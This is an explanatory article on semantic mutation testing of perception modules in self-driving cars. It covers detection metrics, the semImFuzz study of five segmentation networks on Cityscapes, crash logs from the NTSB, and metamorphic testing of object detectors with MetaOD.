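# Semantic mutation testing of perception modules in autonomous driving

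## What perception modules do and what a semantic mutation is

Semantic mutation testing is a way to check the software that a self-driving car uses to interpret its surroundings. A tester starts with a recorded camera image or laser scan whose correct interpretation is known. The tester changes something meaningful in the scene, for example by adding a car or repainting one, and updates the correct interpretation to match. The tester then runs the software on the altered recording and compares its output with the updated interpretation.

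The software being tested is the perception module, the part of a driving system that turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Perception modules rely heavily on neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers can't tell how such a network will respond to an overturned lorry by reading it, so they have to test it on pictures of one, which are scarce. Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, proposed making the missing pictures from existing ones and formally defined the method.

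### From sensor to steering

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides a typical driving system into four modules. The sensing module collects raw data. Cameras record images, radar finds obstacles with radio waves, and lidar measures distances with laser light to produce a cloud of three-dimensional points. The perception module processes these data to locate the car on a map and to find lanes, traffic lights and objects. The planning module predicts where other road users will go and chooses a trajectory. The control module turns that trajectory into steering and braking commands.

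Each module works only from the output of the previous one. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a survey of driving architectures, reports that perception passes planning mostly a list of boxes around objects and the paths those objects are taking. It adds that dividing the system this way makes debugging easier and lets engineers replace one module at a time. The division also lets a tester examine perception alone, without a car or a road. However, if perception misses a pedestrian, the planner has no information about that pedestrian. Some perception errors matter more than others. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that the usual detection scores are only weakly related to planning, so a detector can score higher without the car driving any better.

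Some companies have moved away from this design. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developing "end-to-end" networks that take in raw sensor data and directly output steering commands. Such a network may not produce a list of objects, in which case a tester can only judge the driving. Waymo told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet its safety bar. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned model that still outputs explicit objects and their attributes, partly so that other software can check them while the car drives. Testers can still run perception tests on such a system.

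### Boxes, pixels and four kinds of error

An object detector outputs a rectangular box, a class label such as "car" and a confidence score for each object it finds. A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel of an image or every point of a laser scan. Segmentation shows the outline of things but does not separate objects of the same class, so a row of parked cars may come out as one long patch of "car" pixels, whereas a detector outputs a box for each car it finds.

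A detector can make four main kinds of error: failing to report a real object (a miss), reporting an object that is not there (a ghost), giving an object the wrong label, or putting its box in the wrong position. Telling these apart requires a measure of how well two boxes agree. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers.

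Suppose a car's correct box is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share an area of 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels. The IoU is 8,000/12,000, or about 0.67. Benchmarks commonly accept a box at an IoU of 0.5 or more, so this box would count as correct. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes this rule in its account of PASCAL VOC, an image-recognition benchmark.

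Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, a toolbox for diagnosing detectors, turn the four errors into exact rules with two cut-offs, 0.5 and 0.1:

- Wrong label: the box overlaps a real object by at least 0.5, but the class is wrong.
- Wrong position: the class is right, but the overlap lies between 0.1 and 0.5.
- Ghost: the box overlaps every real object by 0.1 or less, so the detector has taken background for an object.
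- Miss: a real object goes undetected, and no mislabelled or misplaced box accounts for it.

They also count as errors duplicate boxes on one object and boxes that are both mislabelled and misplaced. For the 100-pixel car, the rules accept a box shifted sideways by up to 33 pixels. They count a shift of 34 to 81 pixels as a position error. From 82 pixels, they count the box as a ghost and the car as a miss. These boundaries are benchmarking conventions and don't correspond to any change on the road.

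In a segmentation network's output, the same mistakes appear as areas of mislabeled pixels. A missed pedestrian, for example, is a person-shaped patch labeled "road". IoU also applies to segmentation. For a class such as "car", it is the number of pixels that both the network and the human annotation label "car", divided by the number that at least one of them labels "car". The mean IoU is the average over classes.

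Researchers usually summarise a detector's accuracy on a whole dataset with one number, mean average precision (mAP). The computation, as Bolya and colleagues describe it, first matches each real object to at most one detection of the same class with sufficient overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU). It then ranks all detections of that class by confidence and, at each step down the list, calculates the precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of all real objects found so far). Plotting precision against recall gives a curve. The area under it is the average precision for that class, and the mean over classes is the mAP. The COCO benchmark also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, which rewards tight boxes. A box with an IoU of 0.67 would pass four of the ten.

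A detector can have perfect average precision and still report objects that aren't there. Suppose a dataset contains two cars, and the detector outputs a correct box with confidence 0.9, a ghost with 0.8 and another correct box with 0.7. Taking the boxes in order of confidence, precision is 1, 1/2 and 2/3, and recall is 1/2, 1/2 and 1. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains the usual way to smooth the precision-recall curve before measuring its area, which is to raise the precision at each recall level to the highest value reached at that level or any higher one. The average precision is then ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/3, or about 0.83. If the ghost's confidence were 0.6 instead, the average precision would be 1, because the detector would have found both cars before the ghost entered the list. A planner that acts on every box above 0.5 would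 still brake for the ghost. So although mAP is a reasonable way to rank detectors, it is a poor way to judge a detector's output on a single scene.

### A test case and its mutation

Woodlief and colleagues define a test case as a pair (x, y), where x is a sensor reading and y is a valid interpretation of it. For a segmentation network, y is a map of labelled pixels, and for a detector it would be a list of labelled boxes. The seed is the unmodified pair from which a tester makes new ones. The test oracle is the rule for deciding whether the system's answer is right.

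A semantic mutation is a pair of coordinated changes, one to the reading and one to the interpretation. Call them f and g. The mutated test case is (f(x), g(y)). If P is the perception system, it passes when

distance between P(f(x)) and g(y) < ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Without the tolerance almost every test would fail, since segmentation networks tend to mislabel a few pixels around the edges of objects.

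When the tester adds a car, for example, f pastes it into the image and g relabels the pixels it now occupies as "car". When the tester repaints a car, f changes its colour and g leaves the labels unchanged, because the object is still a car. Removing a pedestrian is harder because the tester has to fill the hole with something plausible and know the correct label for it.

Not every mutation makes sense on every seed, so Woodlief and colleagues attach preconditions that the testing tool checks against the interpretation. For example, the tool can add a car only if there is a road, and repaint a car only if there is at least one in the scene. A mutation operator is a rule for one kind of change together with its preconditions. The mutated reading must also have conformity, meaning that a sensor could have recorded it in some real scene. If a network fails on a picture of a car floating above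 the pavement, the failure is probably a false alarm, meaning that it was caused by an unrealistic edit or a wrong expected answer rather than a fault in the system.

Semantic mutation testing is a form of metamorphic testing, in which testers check a required relation between a system's answers to two related inputs. They can do this even when they don't know the correct answer for either input. For example, repainting one car should not change a network's output for a street scene. In semantic mutation as defined above, the correct answer for the seed is already known because a human has annotated it. Woodlief and colleagues cite an average of more than 90 minutes of human effort to annotate each image in one driving benchmark, and each mutation reuses that work.

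### The same street, changed in other ways

Testers were altering images long before they altered scenes. A whole-image change applies one rule across the entire picture. For example, noise changes pixel values at random, blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, and fog reduces contrast. An adversarial example is an input found by searching, within stated limits, for one that makes a model fail.

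| Change to the photograph | Correct interpretation afterwards |
|---|---|
| Noise, blur or light fog | Unchanged |
| Left and right swapped | Swapped in the same way |
| Opaque boxes over parts of the picture | Unclear where a box cuts off a person |
| Tiny pixel changes, chosen by search to fool the network | Unchanged |
| One parked car repainted | Unchanged |
| A car added in the lane ahead | Contains one more car |
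| A pedestrian removed | Contains whatever now fills the gap |

Because adding noise or fog doesn't change what is in an image, the expected answer is already known, but these edits can't test whether the network would find a car that was not in the original photograph. Adding opaque boxes does change the content, but leaves no reliable answer to compare the network's output against. Semantic mutation solves this problem by choosing the new interpretation first and then editing the pixels to match it.

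Semantic mutations and adversarial examples overlap more than the table suggests. Woodlief and colleagues' tool picks mutations without regard to how the network will respond. A tester who instead searched for the most damaging place to add a car would be using semantic mutation to produce adversarial examples.

### Other meanings of "mutation testing"

In software engineering, "semantic mutation" normally means something else. Classical mutation testing plants small faults in a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, to see whether the program's existing tests detect them. A test "kills" a faulty copy, or mutant, if the copy's output differs from the original's. Mutants that survive point to gaps in the tests, unless they behave exactly like the original, in which case no test could kill them. Even a small program can produce many mutants. One experiment mentioned in *Semantic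 mutation testing* (Clark, Dan and Hierons, 2013) produced 951 from a program with 28 executable statements.

"Semantic mutation testing", the title of the paper by Clark, Dan and Hierons, is also an established term with yet another meaning. Their method leaves the program's text unchanged and alters the semantics of its programming language. If N is the program and L the semantics of the language, classical mutation turns (N, L) into (N′, L), while their method turns it into (N, L′). Classical mutants imitate typing errors, while changes to L imitate misunderstandings, such as when a programmer copies a formula from one language into another that truncates numbers differently.

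Both methods evaluate a test suite, and a high count of killed mutants suggests that the tests are good at detecting faults. Testing a perception module instead involves mutating the inputs while leaving the network unchanged, so a high count of failures points to weaknesses in the network. Both kinds of work appear in the literature under the name "semantic mutation testing". Woodlief and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling their method semantic fuzzing, after fuzz testing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs.

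### Why recorded driving is not enough

An alternative to editing recordings is to collect more of them. Woodlief and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation study which estimated that proving a self-driving car reliable would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and that the fleets of the time would need decades or even centuries to cover that distance. The time estimate now looks outdated. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports that the company's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a driver through December 2025, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

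Most of that mileage, however, is in ordinary traffic. In July 2026 Zoox recalled its robotaxi software because it might not detect heavy smoke at emergency scenes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo cars that could enter freeway construction zones at speed, in part because they might fail to recognise the zone. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* lists earlier Waymo recalls, which concerned collisions with telephone poles, gates and chains, among other things. Perception is not always to blame. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop, a fault that testing perception alone would not have exposed.

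The best-documented perception error in a fatal crash is still the one in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test vehicle running Uber's developmental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, uses the vehicle's data to set out the sequence of events almost tenth by tenth of a second.

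| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the same two paths |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
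| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected an object 5.6 seconds before the crash and tracked it until impact, but never labelled it a pedestrian. The wrong labels then led to wrong predictions of its movement, because the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed and treated an object without a history as stationary. By the time the software recognised an emergency, avoiding the collision required harder braking than its design allowed. Uber had also programmed it to delay braking for one second, out of concern about false alarms.

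According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was that the human operator was looking at her phone instead of monitoring the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor safety-risk procedures among the contributing factors. Uber's fleet had already travelled that route about 50,000 times, but the system still did not handle a person crossing mid-block, a case its design did not consider. After the crash, Uber revised the software and told investigators that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

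A semantic mutation could have tested the system on this case beforehand by adding a person pushing a bicycle to a recording of the empty road and adding "pedestrian" to the expected answer. A test on single frames might well have revealed the wrong label, but it would not have revealed the discarded tracking history, which only matters over a sequence.

A more recent crash involved an apparent miss. In March 2024 a Ford in Philadelphia, running a hands-free system that the driver must supervise, hit a stopped car at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and two people died. The log in the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) shows "No vehicle" from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact. The stopped car appears only at 0.4 seconds, with a confidence of 0 out of 5. The driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone. The board also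 concluded that the Ford's collision-avoidance systems likely could not handle a stationary car at night and at highway speed. When Ford built the car, none of the three safety-rating programmes whose protocols the board reviewed tested such systems against a stopped vehicle at more than 50 mph.

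## A camera test worked through: repainting cars and adding cars and people

Woodlief and colleagues built a tool, semImFuzz, that applies semantic mutation to photographs from a single front-facing camera. Its three mutation operators are repainting a car, adding a car and adding a person. The team made 50,000 mutants with each operator and ran five semantic segmentation networks on all 150,000.

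### Choosing the seeds

The seeds come from Cityscapes, a public set of street photographs, mostly from German cities. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes how annotators outlined and labelled the contents of 5,000 images by hand. The team published the labels for 3,475 images and kept back the other 1,525 to score networks for a public ranking. The team avoided recording in heavy rain and snow, so mutants made from Cityscapes images don't show such weather.

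Before mutating anything, Woodlief and colleagues ran NVIDIA's SemSeg, the network with the highest benchmark score, on every seed image. They discarded the 42 images on which it labelled fewer than 95% of pixels correctly, which left 3,433. If a network already labels the original photograph poorly, a failure on the edited version is weak evidence that the edit caused it.

SemSeg may have done so well partly because it had already been trained on the seed images. Tao, Sapra and Catanzaro (2020), in *Hierarchical Multi-Scale Attention for Semantic Segmentation*, trained the version behind their best benchmark result on the training and validation images of Cityscapes, which together make up the 3,475 seeds. The other four networks had probably been trained on most of the seeds too, since 2,975 of them form the dataset's standard training set. Networks usually score higher on images they were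 trained on, so part of any drop after a mutation may come from losing that advantage. Where possible, it is better to use seeds that the network was not trained on.

### Repainting a car

To repaint a car, the tool represents each of the car's pixels by hue (the position on the colour wheel), saturation (how vivid the colour is) and lightness (from black to white). It then shifts the hue of the whole car and leaves the label map unchanged.

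Changing only the hue leaves the windows looking the same, because they are nearly black in most photographs and a black pixel stays black whatever its hue. A white pixel also stays white, so if a car's average lightness is above 100, the tool first darkens its light pixels by a random 20 to 50 units and makes the pale ones more vivid so that the hue shift visibly changes their color.

Any car could be any colour, so a repainted car always passes the conformity check. Some results are still unrealistic. Red brake lights turn blue along with the bodywork, and a car with strong glare can break up into blocky patches of colour.

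### Adding a car or a person

These two operators need a library of objects to add. The tool builds it by using the label maps to cut unobstructed cars and people out of the seeds. A car must measure at least 100 pixels along the longer side of its bounding box, and a person at least 50, because smaller objects would be less likely to affect the network's output.

The tool then picks a seed, selects an object at random and runs three conformity checks. If the object fails any check, the tool selects another. If it passes all three, the tool pastes it into the seed at the same pixel position it had in its original photograph and labels the matching pixels in the label map "car" or "person".

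| Check | What it prevents | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The two photographs have their vanishing points in the same quarter of the picture | Objects seen from a very different angle | Objects of the wrong size |
| The lower-left corner of the object's box is on the road | Cars in the sky or inside buildings | Cars partly off the road or on top of a pedestrian |
| The object's median brightness is within 5 units (about 2%) of that of the pixels it will cover | Sunlit cars in deep shade | Wrong reflections and missing shadows |

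Pasting at the same pixel position saves the tool from calculating how large the object should be. This works only if both photographs come from similar cameras and have the same vanishing point, where the parallel edges of the road appear to meet. On flat ground, a simple formula gives an object's height in the picture:

height in pixels = (real height ÷ camera height) × (rows of pixels between the horizon and the object's base)

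Suppose a car's wheels touch the road at row 600, counting from the top, and the horizon in the photograph it was cut from is at row 440, 160 rows higher. In the seed, the horizon is at row 500 because the camera was tilted differently, so row 600 is 100 rows below it. A real car at that row of the seed would be 100/160, or 62.5%, as tall, so the pasted car is 1.6 times as tall as it should be.

Two photographs almost never have exactly the same vanishing point, so the tool only checks whether the two points fall in the same quarter of the picture. In Cityscapes a quarter is 1,024 pixels wide and 512 high, so horizons at rows 440 and 500 can count as a match and the oversized car passes. Smaller regions would catch more such cars but leave fewer objects to choose from. *Exploring Geometric Consistency for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2021) describes a method that avoids this trade-off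 by first choosing a distance of up to 60 metres and then calculating the object's size and position from it, again assuming flat ground.

The road check tests only a single point, so it accepts a car with its right wheels on the pavement but rejects one with its left wheels there. It also rejects most pedestrians, who tend to be on pavements, which is probably why adding a person takes the tool slightly longer than adding a car.

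The tool allows an added object to cover others, since a car that half hides a pedestrian is realistic and a useful test. But it cannot distinguish a car in front of a pedestrian from a car in the same place as one. In one published example, a car stands on top of a person walking a dog. Distinguishing these cases requires distances, which Woodlief and colleagues left to future work. Cityscapes helps somewhat because Cordts and colleagues recorded it with a stereo camera, from which software can estimate distance. Their annotators also worked from back to front, so the labels record which object is in front.

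The brightness check compares the object with the background it will cover, so it cannot separate the object's colour from the lighting. It may reject a white car on dark asphalt even if both were in the same sunshine, and accept a white car from a shady street on sunlit concrete. It also favours objects about as bright as their background, which may be harder to see.

The tool adds no shadows, because working out where they fall requires a model of the scene and its light sources. Later projects have addressed lighting and shadows. *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes adding computer-generated pedestrians to Cityscapes images with lighting learned from the scenes. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of driving models, inserts obstacles with their shadows. An ordinary object detector found 99.3% of the obstacles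 visible to the front camera.

### Scoring a mutant

Woodlief and colleagues compare each network with itself:

drop = percentage of pixels correct on the seed − percentage correct on the mutant

They ignore drops of less than 1 percentage point, which may just be the usual errors at the edges of objects. They call anything larger an inconsistency: moderate from 1 to 5 points, significant from 5 to 10 and extreme above 10. A network that scores 85% on the seed and 78% on the mutant has dropped 7 points, which is a significant inconsistency.

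Subtracting the seed's score removes errors that the network makes on both images and most of the effect of doubtful labels. When two annotators labelled the same 30 Cityscapes images, they agreed on only 96% of pixels, so a cut-off of 1 point would mean little if applied to a single score.

The measure is much less sensitive to small objects. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, so a drop of 1 point means about 21,000 more wrong pixels, or slightly fewer because some pixels aren't scored. A person 50 pixels tall and 20 wide covers at most 1,000. If a network missed that person completely, its score would fall by about 0.05 points and the test would not record an error. To cause a 1-point drop, a missed person would have to be, for example, 300 pixels tall and 70 wide, which is nearly a third of the picture's height. The study therefore can't show how often the networks missed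 the people it added.

Cordts and colleagues had already noticed that the usual benchmark score is biased towards large objects. They proposed a second score that gives more weight to the pixels of small objects. Each pixel's weight is the average size of objects in its class divided by the size of the object it belongs to. A tester could use the same weights to calculate the drop, but would still need to check separately for missed objects.

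### A truck labelled as a building

Of the three failures that Woodlief and colleagues illustrate, the most severe is by a network called EfficientPS. In the seed image, a truck fills a large part of the picture. The tool pasted a car in front of it, so the correct output was a car with the rest of the truck visible behind it. EfficientPS instead labelled part of the truck as building and gave the rest no usable label. Its score dropped by 23.3 points, or nearly half a million pixels, which is more than five times the area of the camera car's own bonnet at the bottom of each image.

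Woodlief and colleagues do not explain why one car had such an effect, but the network's design suggests a reason. According to Mohan and Valada's *Efficient Panoptic Segmentation* (2020), one part of EfficientPS detects individual objects, such as cars and trucks, and another assigns a class to every pixel. The final output includes an object only if the first part detects it with a confidence of at least 0.5. The network fills the gaps with background classes, such as building or road, from the second part.

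Suppose the added car pushed the confidence for the truck below 0.5. The truck would drop out of the list of objects and leave a gap. In that gap, pixels that the second part classified as building would be labeled building, and pixels it still classified as truck would stay empty, because truck is not a background class. This would explain both kinds of wrong pixel, though nobody appears to have tested it.

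In the other two examples, adding a person caused EfficientPS to label the bus behind as a train (a drop of 1.37 points), and adding a car caused it to label only part of a train (a drop of 5.25 points). Each time, the error was on the large vehicle in the background. A tester who checked only the added object's pixels would have missed all three failures.

Networks were already weaker on some of these vehicles. On the Cityscapes benchmark, Tao and colleagues report an IoU of 96.9% for cars but 85.8% for trains and 79.8% for trucks. The effect also occurs in object detection. *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) reports that pasting an object into a photograph caused detectors to stop detecting cups and books elsewhere in the picture and to relabel a chair as a couch.

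### Results on five networks

Of the 150,000 mutants, 884 (0.59%) produced an inconsistency in at least one network. Some affected several networks, so there were 1,210 inconsistencies in total. Counting one inconsistency for each of the 884 mutants leaves 326, so at most 326 mutants affected more than one network and at least 558 affected only one. For most of these mutants, failure therefore depended on the network as well as the scene.

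Adding cars caused 877 inconsistencies, adding people caused 280, and repainting cars caused 53. Woodlief and colleagues note that repainting a car changes as many pixels as adding the same car to another image. They conclude that changing a large area of the image is not enough to expose errors and that testers need to change what the scene contains.

Some of the difference between 877 and 53 could come from flaws in the pasted cars, which may have the wrong size, the wrong lighting and no shadow. A repainted car keeps its own shadow, outline and surroundings. The published false-alarm rates are not broken down by operator. Training may also have prepared the networks for new colours. Tao and colleagues randomly altered the colours of SemSeg's training images, although Mohan and Valada mention only flipping and resizing for EfficientPS. Every network had also seen real cars in many colours.

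The two networks with the best benchmark scores had the most inconsistencies, 477 for EfficientPS and 211 for SemSeg. The other three together accounted for the remaining 522. All 20 extreme cases came from three of the five networks.

| Network | Benchmark score (mean IoU, %) | False alarms, drops of 1–5 points | False alarms, 5–10 points | False alarms, over 10 points | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
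| SemSeg | 85.4 | 11% | 67% | 50% | 3.4 |
| EfficientPS | 84.2 | 43% | 47% | 53% | 0.8 |
| DecoupleSegNet | 83.7 | 38% | 75% | none found | 1.4 |
| SDCNet | 83.5 | 42% | 0% | 0% | 1.3 |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 83.3 | 28% | 67% | none found | 0.6 |

Woodlief and colleagues suggest that the highest-scoring networks may be more brittle under certain conditions. Five networks whose scores differ by 2.1 points are weak evidence for this, and EfficientPS's high count could be due to how it assembles its output rather than to its benchmark score. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) includes a much larger comparison, of 76 segmentation networks, and reports that those that scored higher on ordinary images also tended to be somewhat more robust to noise, blur and simulated weather. Those changes affect the whole image without changing what is in it, so the result doesn't show how better networks respond to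 added cars, but it does make it unlikely that they are more fragile in general.

### How many failures were real

To estimate the false alarms, the three authors looked at every mutant that caused a drop of more than 5 points and at a 10% sample of those that caused smaller drops. They counted an image as a false alarm if any of them considered it unrealistic.

If the false-alarm rates are accurate, EfficientPS had about 225 to 270 real failures and SemSeg had no more than about 190, a much smaller gap than in the raw counts. But the rates come from small samples. The one-tenth sample of SemSeg's moderate cases had at most 21 images, so its 11% rate is based on about two false alarms.

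For four of the five networks, false alarms were more common among drops of 5 to 10 points than among smaller ones. Badly pasted objects seem to cause large errors. Woodlief and colleagues suggest that developers look at the largest drops first, which would put many of the worst edits first. They argue that this is acceptable because rejecting an unrealistic image takes a few seconds. At five seconds each, one person could go through all 884 mutants in about 75 minutes.

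The reviewers may also have accepted some images they should have rejected. *Humans Are Easily Fooled by Digital Images* (2015) cites research showing that people are poor at noticing inconsistent shadows, reflections and perspective, and an experiment in which participants identified only 38.3% of altered images. However, it helped that the reviewers knew how their own tool goes wrong, and the review was stricter because one objection was enough to reject an image.

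Woodlief and colleagues also tried training a neural network to reject unrealistic mutants, using more than 48,000 images, some from Cityscapes and some from their tool. The network learned to tell edited images from originals but not realistic edits from unrealistic ones, because nobody had sorted the edited images into those two groups. They considered checking 24,000 images by hand too expensive, although at five seconds each it would take one person about 33 hours. They also suspected that a classifier for images of this size would need far more data.

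### What the choices cost

The tool made mutants quickly, taking an average of 0.1 seconds to repaint a car and about 0.6 seconds to add a car or a person. At that speed, making all 150,000 mutants takes about 19 hours, while running the five networks on them one after another takes about 13 days. Labelling as many new photographs by hand, at 90 minutes each, would take 225,000 hours. But the mutants all reuse the same 3,433 scenes, so they don't show new places as new photographs would.

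Discarding difficult seeds removed only 1.2% of the images. But even the best network already had trouble with those scenes, and an extra car might have turned a mediocre result into a dangerous one. Woodlief and colleagues acknowledge this loss. They score each network by how much its performance drops from the seed image, so they could have kept the difficult images and reported them separately.

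Random selection was less efficient than guided selection, which would use the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. On average the tool made 170 mutants for every one that exposed an inconsistency. *SimADFuzz* (2024), which tests complete driving systems in simulation, gives an idea of the possible gain. Its guided version found 24 distinct violations in three hours, while a fully random version found 14. Woodlief and colleagues planned to add guidance later. Random selection did make their comparison of the five networks fairer, because all five faced the same tests. A search guided by one network's errors would have collected images that were especially hard for that network.

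The tool can also add only objects that the dataset labels. Woodlief and colleagues wanted to add crashed cars because they expected deformed vehicles to be harder to recognise, but Cityscapes has no label for them, so the tool cannot find any to copy. Cityscapes labels distinguish pedestrians from riders but not adults from children. Another driving dataset, nuScenes, labels adults and children separately.

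Woodlief and colleagues found no image-editing method at the time that could remove or move objects while keeping the scene realistic and supplying the correct label for every pixel. They built a prototype that removed a car and filled the hole with invented background, but it left distortions and odd lighting where the car had been. Such filling also became less realistic as the hole grew, which is a problem for nearby vehicles because they take up more of the image.

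To move an object in an image, software has to show it from a new angle. The best method the researchers found could shift objects by a few metres or turn them by a few degrees, and could remove an object only if another frame of the video showed what was behind it. They also considered generating a whole photograph from an edited label map, but existing systems left some regions unconstrained and filled them with made-up content. Newer image models have eased some of these limits. *MObI* (2025), for example, can replace an object in a camera image and the matching laser scan together.

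## Setting the expected answer and ruling out false alarms

Woodlief and colleagues could calculate the correct output for every mutant because people had already labelled every pixel of the seeds. Most recorded driving data has no such labels, but a tester can still compare the detector's output on the mutant with its output on the seed, or check the output against a stated requirement. Each of these test oracles misses some faults, and a flawed edit can cause a false alarm under any of them.

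### Where the expected answer comes from

Edited human labels give the tester the most information, because they include the class and position of every object in the mutant. *Object-based Metamorphic Testing through Image Structuring* (2020) notes that many metamorphic tests reuse the seed's expected answer, which fails when the edit changes an object.

*TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests object detectors by editing traffic lights in photographs, and some edits require a new label. To turn a red light green, it shifts the hue, flips the light upside down because the green lamp belongs at the bottom, and changes the label from "stop" to "go". It switches all the red and green lights in the picture at once so that two lights for the same direction still agree. Turning a horizontal light upright makes a left arrow point straight ahead, so the label must change from "go left" to "go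 straight".

Edited labels are unreliable when the original labels are wrong. *Datactive* (2024), a method for locating faults in the data behind object detectors, warns that badly annotated datasets can lead to detection errors. Bad annotations can also make a correct detection look like an error during testing. If an annotator overlooked a distant cyclist, a detector that finds the cyclist appears to make a false detection on every mutant of that seed. Scoring the detector on the seed too, as Woodlief and colleagues did, exposes the problem because the same "error" appears before the edit.

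When the seed image has labels, y, the detector's output on the mutant, P(f(x)), has to agree with the edited labels, g(y). Without labels, P(f(x)) has to agree with g(P(x)), which applies the same edit to the detector's own output on the seed, P(x), instead of to the true labels.

This substitution treats the detector's errors on the seed as correct. If the detector misses a pedestrian in both images, the answers agree and the test passes. If it misses the pedestrian in the seed but finds them in the mutant, the test fails even though the answer on the mutant is right. The detector's error is real, but it occurred on the seed, so a tester who saves the mutant as a hard example has saved the wrong image. The comparison therefore measures consistency, and it works best on seeds that a person has checked at least briefly.

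A stated requirement is a rule that the output must satisfy on many images, such as "report every pedestrian in the car's lane within 40 metres". The title of *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) is itself a very general requirement. *AutoMT* (2025) describes a way to derive such rules from traffic law to test driving models rather than detectors. Three experts rated how well each derived rule matched the law.

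A requirement can be too weak. For example, a detector that labelled every lamp post as a pedestrian would satisfy the one above. The tester can also misjudge whether an image meets the requirement's condition, for example when the pedestrian is barely visible. *RBT4DNN* (2025) generates images to fit written requirements, but its developers had no precise specification for checking those images automatically, so they independently assessed random samples by eye.

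### MetaOD and the unchanged remainder

Wang and Su worked out the comparison with the seed in detail for MetaOD, which they introduced in 2019 as the first metamorphic testing system for object detectors. The system builds each test in four steps:

1. It cuts objects out of photographs to make a library.
2. It chooses an object that fits the seed image.
3. It pastes the object where it overlaps nothing that is already there.
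4. It runs the detector on both images, ignores the answer on the inserted object and requires all other detections to be unchanged.

If x′ is the image with the object added and N is whatever the detector reports for that object, the relation is

P(x′) \ N = P(x)

where the backslash means "without". Two runs seldom produce exactly the same boxes, so Wang and Su measure agreement with mAP. They treat the detections on the seed as the correct answer and score the remaining detections on the mutant against them. The mutant passes only if the mAP is 100%.

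Suppose a street scene contains two cars, a pedestrian and a traffic light, and the detector reports all four on the seed. The tester adds a bicycle on an empty stretch of road. The table shows possible answers on the mutant, with the average precision (AP) for each class that the detector reported on the seed.

| Answer on the mutant | AP for car, pedestrian, light | mAP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
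| All four objects and the bicycle | 1, 1, 1 | 100% | Pass |
| All four objects but no bicycle | 1, 1, 1 | 100% | Pass |
| The pedestrian is missing | 1, 0, 1 | 67% | Fail |
| One car has the label "truck" | 0.5, 1, 1 | 83% | Fail |
| All four, the bicycle and a ghost car with low confidence | 1, 1, 1 | 100% | Pass |

The test ignores the inserted bicycle, so it passes even when the detector misses it. This avoids false alarms from a badly pasted object, but on a road, missing a bicycle may be the most dangerous error. *Composite metamorphic relations for integration testing* (2023) gives a stricter relation. For example, after someone adds a cat that doesn't interact with the other animals in a scene, a cat detector must find the new cat and every cat it found before. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) applies the same requirement to vehicles that share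 their sensor data, and also requires that the system not report a deleted object.

The ghost car, by contrast, violates the formula but passes because mAP ignores a false box that ranks below all the correct ones. To catch ghost objects, a tester should match the boxes one to one and count those left over. Some relations permit extra boxes by design. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) describes one that requires only that every object detected in the first image also be detected in the second, or P(x) ⊆ P(x′). The tester then doesn't have to decide which box belongs to the inserted object.

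Wang and Su ran MetaOD on eight object detectors, including commercial ones. Of 292,206 images, 38,345 (13%) produced erroneous results, and all those they checked by hand were recognition failures. They also retrained a detector with such images.

This rate is far above the 0.59% of mutants that exposed an inconsistency in the segmentation networks that Woodlief and colleagues tested, but the two tests count different things. MetaOD can report an error when a detector loses one small object, while the segmentation test required about 21,000 wrong pixels. The manual check also doesn't identify what caused an error. A detector that loses a pedestrian after an edit has made a mistake, but the cause could be the bicycle or the edge that the pasting left around it.

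### Whether an object elsewhere should matter

Under MetaOD's relation, a new object should not affect the detection of objects it doesn't touch. This is a reasonable requirement for a detector, since a pedestrian is still there after someone parks a bicycle across the street, but it does not describe how detectors work.

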